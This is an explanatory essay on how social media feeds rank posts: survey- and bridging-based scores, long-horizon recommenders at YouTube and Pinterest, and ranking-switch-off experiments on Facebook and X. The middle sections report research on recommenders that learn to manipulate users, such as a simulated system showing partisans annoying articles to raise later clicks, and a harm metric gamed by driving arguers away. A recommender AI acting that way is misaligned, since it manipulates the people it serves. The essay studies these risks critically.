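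One platform's predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers. If both follow a normal distribution, the 1% of posts with the best predicted answers would average about 0.5 standard deviations better than the mean, compared with 2.7 if the predictions were perfect. Weak predictions can therefore improve a feed overall, even though they are nearly useless for judging any particular post.

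Wording matters too. Participants often got different results from asking whether a post made the user angry than from asking whether it would make people angry. Most answers on five-point scales were 4 or 5, so YouTube tried a scale on which four of the five options were positive. Such surveys can still be useful. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to a "worth your time" question when ranking political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

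**Surveys about people's lives** come closest to measuring long-term welfare, since they ask about well-being or feelings towards political opponents. But ranking changes typically shift these measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. An experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. It produces one result for one ranking change after several months, while the consequential ranking model needs a cost at every step. Small averages can also hide large effects on a few people, because a 1% change for everyone and a 10% change for a tenth of users produce the same average.

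**Bridging scores** are higher for posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Suppose 90% of left-wing users and 10% of right-wing users approve of one post, while half of each group approves of another. If the groups are equally large, both posts have 50% approval overall. A simple bridging score, the lower of the two groups' approval rates, is 10% for the first post and 50% for the second.

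Twitter used a version of this idea in Birdwatch, later renamed Community Notes, where users write notes to correct posts or add context. Birdwatch favoured notes that appealed to users on both sides of the main division among them, and Twitter's researchers found these notes more helpful and better at correcting false information. Facebook found in 2020 that comments that engaged people with diverse politics tended to be much higher quality than those that appealed to one side.

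A new post has no bridging score until enough people from different groups have reacted to it, unless the platform predicts their reactions. The platform also has to infer which users usually disagree, and a campaign could use fake accounts to imitate users on the other side. Even without manipulation, the score measures agreement rather than truth, so a falsehood that both sides believe would score high, and an accurate report that embarrasses one party might score low.

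KGI describes two smaller platforms that use what it calls bridging. Sparkable promotes posts rated highly by users who have disagreed on other topics. The video platform Dailymotion recommends videos with a strong or different opinion on topics a user has enjoyed. Dailymotion's approach is closer to the mixed feed in the last section, so its effect depends more on whether opposing content attracts or repels people.

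**Social science scales** can also be used to score posts. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) started with a political science measure of anti-democratic attitudes. Its eight parts are hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence, support for undemocratic candidates, opposition to cooperation between parties, social distrust, social distance, and biased judgement of politicised facts. The researchers turned these into instructions for human raters, then into prompts for the language model GPT-4, which scored how strongly a post promoted each attitude. They then added up the eight scores.

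The result is called a *societal objective function*, meaning a social science concept in a form that a ranking system can optimise. Its scores correlated at 0.75 with those of human raters. A language model can score any post with text almost immediately, so this method covers as many posts as a classifier but doesn't need thousands of labelled examples for each new concept.

Agreement with human raters shows that GPT-4 scored the posts much as they did, but not that the posts change readers' attitudes, which the original scale measured. Testing that effect takes experiments, and in those by Jia and colleagues, downranking high-scoring posts did reduce partisan animosity. Adding the eight parts is also debatable, because a post that opposes a deal between parties can then count as much as one that supports violence. Writers who know the scoring criteria could use hints or irony instead of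 open hostility.

Scores for single posts leave out the balance of the whole feed. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) cared about diversity and balance across a feed, not just individual posts. The consequential ranking model could account for this because its step cost depends on the whole ranking. For example, a platform could raise the step cost whenever the top ten posts all came from one political side.

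### How planning can magnify a wrong score

Errors in the harm score distort a planner's ranking more than a one-step rule's. Suppose two posts are equally harmless, but a classifier scores one of them 0.05 too high at every step. The original model is equally likely to put either post first, and whichever starts first stays there for 20 steps. With λ at 0.5, a one-step rule multiplies the wrongly scored post's odds of coming first by exp(−0.05/0.5), or 0.90, which lowers its chance from 50% to 48%. A planner adds up the error over all 20 steps and multiplies the odds by exp(−1/0.5), or 0.14, which lowers the chance from 50% to 12%.

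Random errors would largely cancel out over 20 steps, but an inaccurate rating for a website or a classifier's bias against a dialect repeats at every step. These consistent errors do the most damage where early position has lasting effects, which is also where planning could help most. A platform can limit the damage by checking the results against a measure it did not use in ranking, such as a random survey.

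### Who may choose the cost?

Even a perfectly accurate welfare score would leave open who should decide what it measures. Platforms now decide, and they have some claim to do so. They have the data, can run experiments, and already make such judgements whenever they set a ranking weight. They also have reasons beyond retention to care about quality, including pressure from advertisers, regulators and app stores. However, most earn money from advertising, so they have an incentive to choose measures of welfare that do not reduce time spent on the service.

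Platforms choose the questions in user surveys, so they can make a decision they have already taken look like the users' own. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation.

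Users could also set the objective themselves. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people chose how much weight their feeds should give to different values, and a language model scored posts for those values. The order of the resulting feeds did not correlate with the engagement-based order.

Few people use such controls when they have to look for them. According to an internal Meta document, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when this was optional, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default, so whoever sets the default makes the decision for most users. Users may also misjudge what their feeds already show them. In the study by Epstein and colleagues, members of both parties thought X amplified values that matched their own at least slightly, but on average the match was negative.

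In Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Epstein warns that ranking by personal values could produce feeds that merely echo people's tastes. Letting each user choose their own ranking also gives no say to other people the feed affects. For example, someone may be content with a feed full of rumours about a neighbour, who bears much of the harm.

This is the main argument for giving the public a role. Stanford HAI's *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* argues that a system optimising only individual values cannot take account of society, so it should include societal values such as democracy directly. Jia and colleagues suggest that participatory processes could help choose these values. KGI's *Better Feeds* (2025) advises policymakers on long-term user value and rejects the idea that they must choose between today's feeds and chronological ones.

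One danger of public control is that a government that defines harm could define criticism of itself as harmful. In experiments by Jia and colleagues, participants did not feel that their freedom of speech was threatened by feeds that downranked or removed anti-democratic posts. That is reassuring about the feeds, but it doesn't settle who should have the power to design them.

Users, the public and platforms could share the decision. Users could choose among tastes and topics, a public process could define a short list of harms to other people, and platforms could build the ranking and publish the results. Someone would still have to set the trade-off weight λ. A platform could accept the public's list of harms but choose a λ so large that the feed hardly changed.

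### Is polarisation always a harm?

Some political conflicts are worth having. The American civil rights movement deepened divisions in the 1960s, and a feed that kept people calm by hiding its protests would have helped to preserve segregation. Parties that disagree sharply also give voters a clearer choice. On this view, penalising polarisation in a feed's ranking favours those who benefit from the status quo.

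The usual reply is that a ranking can penalise hostility without penalising disagreement. Jia and colleagues separate affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the opposing party, from issue polarisation, which is disagreement over questions such as abortion or gun control, and aim to reduce only the first. Two people can want opposite laws on abortion without hating each other, and a feed could move threats and insults down while leaving their arguments in place.

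This answers much of the objection, but the distinction is hard to apply to individual posts. A post accusing a party of defending segregation expresses a political position and is also likely to make readers feel colder towards that party. If the accusation is true, the colder feelings may be justified, but a score based on warmth towards opponents would still count them as harm. A score limited to support for violence or for ignoring election results would not. It misses much ordinary hostility, but it is easier to defend to people on both sides of a dispute.

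## Does planning further ahead serve users or steer them?

A platform has to decide how far ahead to look as well as what to measure. Some large platforms already rank posts for outcomes hours or weeks later, but these are mostly viewing time and return visits. Several researchers worry that a system rewarded for future engagement will learn to change its users to get it.

### How YouTube began to look ahead

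*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that YouTube used to pick candidates from millions of videos for a separate model to rank. Its training used a policy gradient method, as in Algorithm 2 of the consequential ranking paper. Each recommendation's score included the rewards that followed over the next 4 to 10 hours. A recommended video that the user didn't click received zero reward.

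The model learned from logs of what earlier systems had recommended, so it risked reproducing their recommendations. Chen and colleagues therefore weighted each example by the new model's probability of recommending the video, divided by the old systems' probability. If the old systems recommended a video 1% of the time and the new model would do so 4% of the time, the example counted four times as much. A second correction accounted for users seeing several recommendations at once. It stopped raising a video's probability once the video was already likely to make the list, which left room for the next best. In a live test, the second correction raised viewing time by 0.85%.

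These tests don't show whether looking ahead helped, because the two models in each test used the same reward. The weighting also did not correct for how the new model's later choices would differ from those in the logs. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the correction to several steps.

A second YouTube project came closer to a test of planning. With 100 candidate videos and ten places there are about 6 × 10¹⁹ possible lists, so no system can learn a separate value for each. SlateQ, the method of Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, makes two assumptions to get around this. A user picks at most one item from a list, and only that item affects what the user does next. The long-term value of list A for a user in state s is then

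Q(s, A) = Σ P(i | s, A) × Q̄(s, i)

where P(i | s, A) is the probability that the user picks item i from the list, and Q̄(s, i) is the value of item i once picked, counting both the engagement with it and everything expected afterwards. Picking nothing counts as one of the items.

Suppose a user has a 50% chance of picking a comedy clip, a 30% chance of picking a lecture and a 20% chance of picking nothing. If these choices lead to 10, 30 and 5 minutes of viewing in the long run, the list is worth 5 + 9 + 1 = 15 minutes. The system only has to learn one value per video, and it gets the probabilities from existing click predictions.

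Ie and colleagues tested SlateQ on YouTube's homepage for three weeks. They kept the existing ranking model's network design and inputs but replaced its estimate of immediate engagement with an estimate of long-term engagement. Users with the new version spent more time engaged per session than users with the original. This is good evidence that planning ahead can outperform a well-tuned system that considers only immediate engagement on a real platform, at least when the goal is engagement.

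Looking ahead can also favour better material. In a simulation by Ie and colleagues, low-quality documents shortened users' sessions. The best planner chose documents of much higher quality than the one-step rule did, and so achieved 5% more engagement.

However, SlateQ's second assumption fits misinformation poorly, because it implies that a false headline has no effect on a user who reads it and scrolls past. A platform that used SlateQ to minimise harm would count only harm from rumours that people clicked.

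### Pinterest's downstream rewards

Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) describe a simpler approach used at Pinterest in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*. Return visits are too rare and too delayed to train on directly, so the team looked for behaviour within a session that predicts a user's return.

The researchers studied people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them then used it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Saving posts and following a chain of related posts (which Pinterest calls a "rabbit hole") predicted this change. Clicking on many posts also seemed to predict it, but the relationship reversed once the researchers controlled for how many posts each person had seen.

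Wang and colleagues turned these findings into three rewards:

- **Deeper sessions.** A post earns credit for the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow it in the session, with less credit for later ones.
- **Abandoned views.** A post loses credit if the user opens it, leaves almost at once and does nothing useful afterwards.
- **New interests.** A post earns credit if the user engages with it and it is unlike all their established interests.

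For the first two, the ranking model predicts the reward for each post and adds it to the usual weighted sum. For the third, engineers doubled the weight of the relevant training examples. They tuned the weights in the sum to improve retention while keeping immediate engagement about the same. This is one-step re-ranking with a score that includes a forecast, and it doesn't require a model of how users change.

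The tests on Pinterest's home feed ran for three to four weeks. A session counts as successful if it includes at least one action such as a save, a search or a click.

| Reward | Successful sessions | Total time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | +0.36% | +0.10% |
| Abandoned views | +0.16% | +0.35% |
| New interests | +0.10% | +0.15% |

The number of weekly users also rose by 0.1% with the first reward. These effects are small but statistically significant, and they come from a very large service.

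The penalty for abandoned views at first applied to any view shorter than one second if nothing useful followed. Overall figures for the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that engagement and retention were falling among less active users. A half-second threshold worked better for them, and the results in the table come from the corrected version.

### Why people may return to something that does them little good

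Wang and colleagues argue that deeper actions lead to longer sessions, which bring users back sooner and so improve retention. They acknowledge that their evidence for this chain is observational. People who were already keen on Pinterest probably save more, stay longer and come back sooner, regardless of the ranking.

Even if the chain is causal, people may return out of habit. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people stop visiting a feed that leaves them worse off, so retention at least shows that visits are worthwhile. But people who open an app whenever they are bored, without really deciding to, can keep returning to a feed that leaves them worse off.

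Pinterest's abandoned-view penalty reduced how often users hid and reported posts, which suggests that users disliked less of what they saw. But the published results don't include a survey of whether users thought their time was well spent. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) describes the gap between training measures and long-term satisfaction as a critical bottleneck at YouTube, even though language-model agents there now write reward functions for the production recommender.

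### Hidden incentives to change the audience

A system can predict clicks more accurately by getting better at prediction or by making its users more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies the second possibility. A recommender might strengthen people's existing interests, or drive away the people whose clicks are hard to guess. Either change improves its accuracy, and an ordinary accuracy measure doesn't show whether the improvement came from better prediction or more predictable users.

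Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive that exists and one that a learning system can detect. A one-step system normally can't detect the benefit of changing its users, because that benefit arrives later. They call such an incentive hidden and show that changing the training method can reveal it.

One test is a game in which cooperating loses half a point now and gains one point at the next step. A system trained only on its present reward should never cooperate, and ordinary training produced systems that almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many systems in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the systems began to cooperate. Each was still trained on its present reward, but the selection process favoured those that had cooperated earlier.

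The same thing happened in a simulated news service where showing an article increased interest in its topic, and users came back more often if they liked the top article. Population-based training made predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. In most runs, a single type of user dominated after a few hundred steps. The designers built these effects on users into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that the training method can amplify them.

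A platform may steer its users even if its ranking models look only one step ahead, because companies also select among models. If engineers test 20 sets of ranking weights and keep the one with the best retention after a month, they are running a selection process much like population-based training. The winning set may have retained more users by changing them, even though the models don't plan ahead and no engineer intended it.

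### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines the problem more precisely. A recommendation can increase later clicks because the user likes it, or because it changes the user's opinions so that they click more on later recommendations. By this definition, a system exploits the second effect, and so tampers with its users, if its recommendations would ever differ from those of a system trained the same way in a world where recommendations could not affect opinions.

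In one simulation, a system recommended 30 articles to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Each right-wing article raised that user's chance of clicking later left-wing articles, up to 75%. Right-wing users reacted to left-wing articles in the same way, while centrists' chances of clicking stayed the same.

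The system used Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action by trial and error. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their preferences. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked, before switching in the second half to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrists what they preferred. While the system was showing left-wing users right-wing articles, or the reverse, an observer might have mistaken the feed for an effort to expose people to opposing views.

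A shorter version shows why this pays. Suppose the platform makes ten recommendations to a user who clicks 40% of articles from their own side and 10% from the other side. Each opposing article multiplies the chance of a click on the user's own side by 1.2, up to 75%. A one-step policy always shows the user's own side, because 40% is more than 10%. It gets four clicks on average and leaves the user unchanged. A far-sighted policy can show some opposing articles first:

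| Opposing articles shown first | Expected clicks in total | Own-side click rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (one-step policy) | 4.00 | 40% |
| 1 | 4.42 | 48% |
| 2 | 4.81 | 58% |
| 3 (best) | 5.14 | 69% |
| 4 | 4.90 | 75% |

The best plan is to show the user three opposing articles, which annoy them, and then own-side articles, which they now click more often. The first opposing article loses 0.3 clicks immediately but raises the click rate for each later own-side article by 0.08, so it is worthwhile only if at least four more recommendations follow. With a horizon of four recommendations or fewer, the far-sighted policy would behave the same as the one-step policy.

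Two features of the original simulation weaken the case for concern. First, it assumes that opposing articles repel people. If they attracted people instead, showing them would lower the click rate on the user's own side, and this particular strategy would fail. Second, a crude rule that recommended at random for the first ten steps and then stuck with the most successful source earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept arriving at the tampering strategy when others did about as well. But the crude rule also showed about three opposing articles to each partisan user, so some of its success may have come from polarising people by accident.

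### Estimating the change before it happens

Platforms could try to predict how a new recommender will change people before they launch it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) use users' past choices to train a neural network that estimates a person's current tastes from their history. The network is trained to make estimates that predict the person's next choice. The researchers then simulate users interacting with the new recommender and track how their tastes change.

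They also need a standard for judging the changes, so they value each chosen item in three ways: by the user's current tastes, by the tastes the user started with, and by the tastes the user would have developed with a random feed. Maximising only the first value is ordinary engagement. Maximising the sum of all three penalises a system for giving people things that only their altered selves would enjoy. The results in the simulation were as follows, with small differences in the sums due to rounding:

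| Policy | Current tastes (engagement) | Starting tastes | Tastes under a random feed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, planning produced 31% more engagement than the one-step policy, but the items users chose had no value when judged by their original tastes. The one-step policy changed users in the same direction, but less. With the penalty, planning gave the best total. Whether planning further ahead improved the results therefore depended on the objective.

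The penalised policies were bound to score well on the sum, since they were trained on it. Comparing the last two rows is fairer because both policies used the same objective, but the penalised planner got 15% less engagement than the penalised one-step policy and 30% less than the unpenalised planner. Carroll and colleagues also chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and acknowledge that real platforms may differ.

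The method still worked when the researchers replaced the true rules of user behaviour with the network's estimates. A penalised planner trained on those estimates scored 15.52, against 3.36 for an unpenalised one. But the estimates were too favourable to the unpenalised planner in the table, which was the most important policy to catch. They put its sum at 8.91, when the true figure was 6.33.

### Does staying close to the original ranking protect users?

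Consequential ranking plans ahead only to reduce harm, so its objective doesn't directly reward annoying the user in the ten-step example. But if the original ranking already annoys the user, the KL penalty penalises changing that behaviour.

Suppose the original model puts a provocative article first 95% of the time because this increases later clicks. The article causes 0.5 more harm than the alternative, including later effects, and the trade-off weight λ is 0.5. The optimal model multiplies the article's odds of coming first by exp(−1), or about 0.37. The odds fall from 19 to 1 to about 7 to 1, so the article still comes first 87% of the time. If the original model had put each article first half the time, the provocative one would now come first 27% of the time. Getting from 95% to 27% would take a difference in harm about four times as large.

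The penalty measures how much the new model's rankings differ from the original's, not how much users change, so a new model can stay close to the original at every step and still change users a lot over many months. Carroll and colleagues penalise the change in users directly, which is what a platform worried about manipulation would want to limit.

One remedy is to add a second penalty, for departing from a baseline that people have reason to trust. With weights λ₁ and λ₂ on the two penalties, the best model for a single choice is proportional to

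(original)^(λ₁/(λ₁+λ₂)) × (trusted)^(λ₂/(λ₁+λ₂)) × exp(−harm/(λ₁+λ₂))

If the trusted baseline rates the two articles equally and each weight is 0.25, the provocative article comes first 62% of the time. If a platform used the trusted baseline alone, that would fall to 27%, but the platform would lose the original model's information about what people find interesting.

A trustworthy baseline is hard to find. Carroll and colleagues call their use of users' starting tastes very crude, because a system that preserved those tastes perfectly would stop people from developing new interests. On an established platform, earlier rankings have also partly shaped those tastes. A random feed avoids the influence of a ranking model but is still influenced by whoever posts the most. Because these baselines are imperfect, Carroll and colleagues combine several.

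### Removing the incentive to change people

A designer can try to stop a learning algorithm from gaining by changing its users, rather than penalising the changes. Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves each algorithm to a different group of users at every step, so that another algorithm benefits from any change it causes. This worked well in their simple tests but not in the simulated news service.

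Another approach rewards the system for the engagement predicted by a fixed model of the user's tastes, rather than for actual engagement. In the ten-step example, the fixed model would put the own-side click rate at 40% whatever the platform had shown, so opposing articles would bring no benefit and the planner would never show them. But Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that a person who becomes interested in politics for their own reasons would keep getting a feed built for their old tastes. Updating the model solves that problem only if the platform can distinguish natural changes from those it caused.

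A further difficulty is that preventing harm can also depend on accounting for how recommendations change people. In the earlier example of Ana and Ben, the planner kept their opinions from drifting apart because it took those changes into account. If a planner ignored its effects on people, it couldn't exploit them, but it also couldn't prevent polarisation.

Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest a compromise in which a system would combine several models, each representing a different interest, and bar only the model representing the user's engagement from planning ahead. Consequential ranking has roughly this form if its original ranking model looks only one step ahead. However, the model that plans ahead to reduce harm could still improve its score in unwanted ways. If it measures harm by the number of uncivil comments, for example, it could lower that number by boring the people who argue until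 they leave.

### Long-term targets as constraints

A platform can also pursue long-term goals without predicting how users will change. Brantley, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking with Long-Term Constraints*, let a platform, a regulator or a user set a target for a whole period, such as giving local artists at least half of all exposure this month or keeping total exposure to spam below a limit. The system then maximises

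total engagement − φ × (shortfall from the target at the end)

where φ is the price of missing the target by one unit. A controller keeps track of progress and adjusts each ranking accordingly. One version also plans for predictable patterns, such as different requests arriving at different times of day.

*Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020) also uses constraints, treating long-term social welfare as a constrained matching problem. Brantley and colleagues mention research that justifies minimum exposure targets as a way to keep content providers viable.

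Setting a target over a long period loses less engagement than applying a fixed quota to every ranking. Suppose a music service has to play 30 local songs in 100 requests. Half the requests come from fans of local music, for whom a local song doesn't reduce engagement, and half from people for whom each one reduces it by 0.2 clicks. A rule that gives each group 15 local songs loses three clicks, while a controller that gives all 30 to the fans loses none.

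The same efficiency could do damage if the target were a limit on misinformation. Since the controller is designed to lose as little engagement as possible, it would show the permitted false stories to the people most likely to click on them. The platform could meet its limit while a small group saw almost nothing else. The controller could also show a month's worth of permitted false stories in the week before an election. Separate limits for each user and each day would help, though every extra limit gives up some of the engagement the controller would otherwise preserve.

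Outsiders can understand and check targets much more easily than a learned estimate of long-term value. Brantley and colleagues treat each request as independent of earlier rankings, which prevents their controllers from planning to benefit from changing users, but also from anticipating such changes. Whoever sets the target has to judge whether limiting exposure will reduce harm.

### What would count as legitimate influence?

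Every ranking affects people to some extent, including a chronological or random one. Carroll and colleagues accept this, and Krueger and colleagues add that some changes are welcome, such as those caused by good arguments or evidence. A feed cannot inform people without changing them. On this view, the goal should be to separate legitimate influence from manipulation, which requires a standard that none of the methods above provides.

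The definition of user tampering is too broad because it includes influence that few people would object to. A language-learning service might recommend easy stories first so that a student can enjoy novels later. This meets the definition because the service would recommend different things if stories couldn't change the student.

A better test might be whether users would accept the method if it were explained to them honestly. The language service could tell students exactly what it was doing, and most would be pleased. A news feed could hardly tell readers that it was showing them irritating articles so that they would click more on their own side's articles afterwards. The test also works for harm reduction. A platform can openly say that it moves insults down to keep arguments civil, but it would probably not want to admit to boring argumentative people into leaving.

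Consent is harder to judge when a feed changes the person giving it. People may sincerely approve of a feed's effect on them, whether it has made them more partisan or calmer. Before changing a ranking, platforms could ask a random sample of users whether they approve of the intended effect, then ask those affected again afterwards. If people object beforehand and approve afterwards, their later approval isn't enough to establish consent, because the ranking helped produce it.

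## What happens when a platform's ranking algorithm is switched off?

The simplest way to test whether engagement ranking harms people is to switch it off for a random group of users, show them the newest posts first, and compare them with users whose feeds stay the same. This needs no harm score or model of how tastes change, so it avoids most of the difficulties in the last three sections. If ranking by predicted engagement makes people more hostile or more misinformed, people who lose it should become less so.

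Researchers switched off the ranking algorithm for some users of Facebook and Instagram in 2020 and of X in 2023, and their political attitudes hardly changed in either case. In the X experiment, researchers also switched the algorithm on for people who had been using the platform without it, and some of their views did change.

### Three changes to Facebook's feed

The US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study was a collaboration between outside academics and Meta, which owns both platforms. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, notes that Meta was closely involved in choosing the research questions and methods. However, the academics took no money from Meta, had the final say on the analysis and published their plans in advance, and Meta could not block any results. Three of the experiments changed the feeds of American users who had agreed to take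 part, from late September to late December 2020.

The first experiment replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed. It included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton School of Public and International Affairs, 2023). Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) found in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* that people with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active there. Some of that time went to competitors, with Iyer reporting increases of 36% for TikTok and 20% for YouTube over the study period.

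On Facebook, the chronological feed also raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds and reduced exposure to uncivil content by almost half. People saw more political content on both platforms, but affective polarisation, disagreement over political issues and political knowledge did not change significantly.

The second experiment kept Facebook's ranking but removed every reshared post. Reshares were how the tap water rumour spread in the earlier example. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports that people saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. Time on Facebook fell by only about 5%, based on the figures in Iyer's summary. Neither polarisation nor beliefs about a range of factual claims changed significantly. However, participants knew less about the news, because reshares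 had brought them accurate stories as well as false ones.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the third experiment, which downranked everything from friends, groups and pages that shared a user's political leaning. This was one-step re-ranking, but the score reflected the source's politics rather than any harm in the post. The experiment included 23,377 users. On a typical day, the control group saw about 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources, while users with the altered feed saw 255, 92 of them from like-minded sources.

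This experiment changed the political mix of the feed much more than the other two did:

| Facebook feed | Content from like-minded sources | Content from opposing sources |
|---|---|---|
| Usual ranking | 53.7% | 20.7% |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% |
| No reshares | 51.1% | 19.7% |
| Like-minded sources downranked | 36.2% | 27.9% |

Downranking like-minded sources also reduced uncivil content from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw, and content from repeat spreaders of misinformation from 0.76% to 0.55%. That is about two fewer such posts a day. Time spent on Facebook did not change significantly. People were more likely than before to engage with the like-minded posts they did see.

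None of this had a measurable effect on the eight attitudes that Nyhan and colleagues had chosen in advance, which included affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The researchers also tested 272 effects on subgroups, such as people with more extreme views, and none was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

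### What a chronological feed takes away

When an experiment replaced Facebook's ranking with a chronological feed, misinformation rose and incivility fell. The change removed the ranking's quality terms along with its engagement predictions, so the experiment tested the ranking system as a whole. One plausible explanation for the result is that the engagement predictions had been promoting uncivil posts while other parts of the system held back unreliable sources.

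A chronological feed gives the most space to whoever posts most often, and platforms have built up their supply of posts on the assumption that something will sort them. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* notes that such a feed does not penalise hyperactive attention seekers, and argues that it is not a reasonable alternative, because users like the content less and see more of it from untrustworthy sources. A chronological feed was not designed to serve users' welfare, so even if it does no better than the usual feed, one designed for that purpose might do better than both.

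A feed that ranks posts almost entirely by engagement allows a cleaner test of engagement ranking. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes such an experiment on the social network Bluesky, with 2,000 American partisans over eight weeks around the 2024 election. The researchers randomly gave each person a feed that imitated the engagement ranking of major platforms, a chronological feed, or a feed that gave less weight to politically extreme users. Engagement ranking systematically amplified contentious posts, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026). This fits both the fall in incivility on Facebook and the angrier tweets that Milli and colleagues found in Twitter's ranked feed. Engagement ranking seems to show people more hostility, but the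 effects of that exposure are much harder to establish.

### Facebook changed its ranking during the experiment

Emergency changes to Facebook's news feed complicate the finding that its algorithm protected people from untrustworthy sources. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 of these "break-glass" changes around the 2020 election. Some made untrustworthy news less visible, which altered the feed that served as the control. Guess and colleagues did not mention the changes.

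Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to track views of news from more than a thousand sources. From 3 November 2020, untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24%, and it stayed lower until early March 2021. Guess and colleagues had found that the algorithmic feed had a 40.9% lower share of untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues conclude that the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of that gap.

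A rough calculation shows how much the emergency changes could have affected the result. On a scale where the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is 100, the algorithmic feed's share is 59. If the emergency changes cut the algorithmic share by 24% throughout the study, it would have been 78 without them, and the gap would have been 22% instead of 41%. But only 51 of the study's 91 days came after 3 November, and if the cut applied only on those days, the gap would have been about 32%. In both cases, Facebook's ordinary ranking still shows less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, though by a smaller margin than the published figure.

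This calculation wrongly treats the two measures as equivalent. Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets using the site Media Bias/Fact Check, whereas Guess and colleagues counted all posts from accounts with two or more misinformation reports. The 24% drop also comes from a comparison over time, not between randomly chosen groups, and Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that a surge in election misinformation could have affected it.

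Tech Policy Press' *We know a little about Meta's break glass measures* (2024) reports that the original research team stands by its process and results, and says it had already cautioned that its findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. The team's paper did acknowledge that a different ranking system might have given different results. That is a fair defence of its conclusions, but readers could not have known that the system had changed partway through. In *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, critics still object that none of the project's original publications explicitly referred to the emergency measures.

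It is less clear what the criticism means for the findings on attitudes. If the emergency measures also reduced inflammatory posts, the control group saw an unusually mild feed, and the experiment would have understated how much Facebook's ordinary ranking affects attitudes. Outsiders cannot check this because the timing and exact effects of most of the 63 changes are not public.

The episode is also some evidence that a platform can reduce exposure to unreliable news by changing its ranking, without advance planning. Bagchi and colleagues suggest that it might be worth keeping such measures outside elections. They cite Facebook employees who claimed that the company dropped the measures for the sake of growth.

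### Turning X's algorithm on as well as off

X lets users choose between a ranked feed ("For you") and a feed of posts from accounts they follow ("Following"), which was chronological in 2023. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without the company's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, they paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

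Before the experiment, 76% of those recruited had been using the ranked feed, and 24% the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure two effects. Among chronological users, they compared people they switched to the algorithm with people who stayed as they were. Among users of the ranked feed, they compared people they switched to the chronological feed with people who kept the algorithm. The table gives the results in standard deviations, with positive numbers for attitudes meaning more conservative ones:

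| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| All attitudes to policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Seeing investigations of Trump as unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |

Among people who switched to the algorithm, 25.2% said the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Negative views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, rose from 33.4% to 40.9%. The sample was too small to compare political groups reliably, but the shift seemed to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views largely unaffected.

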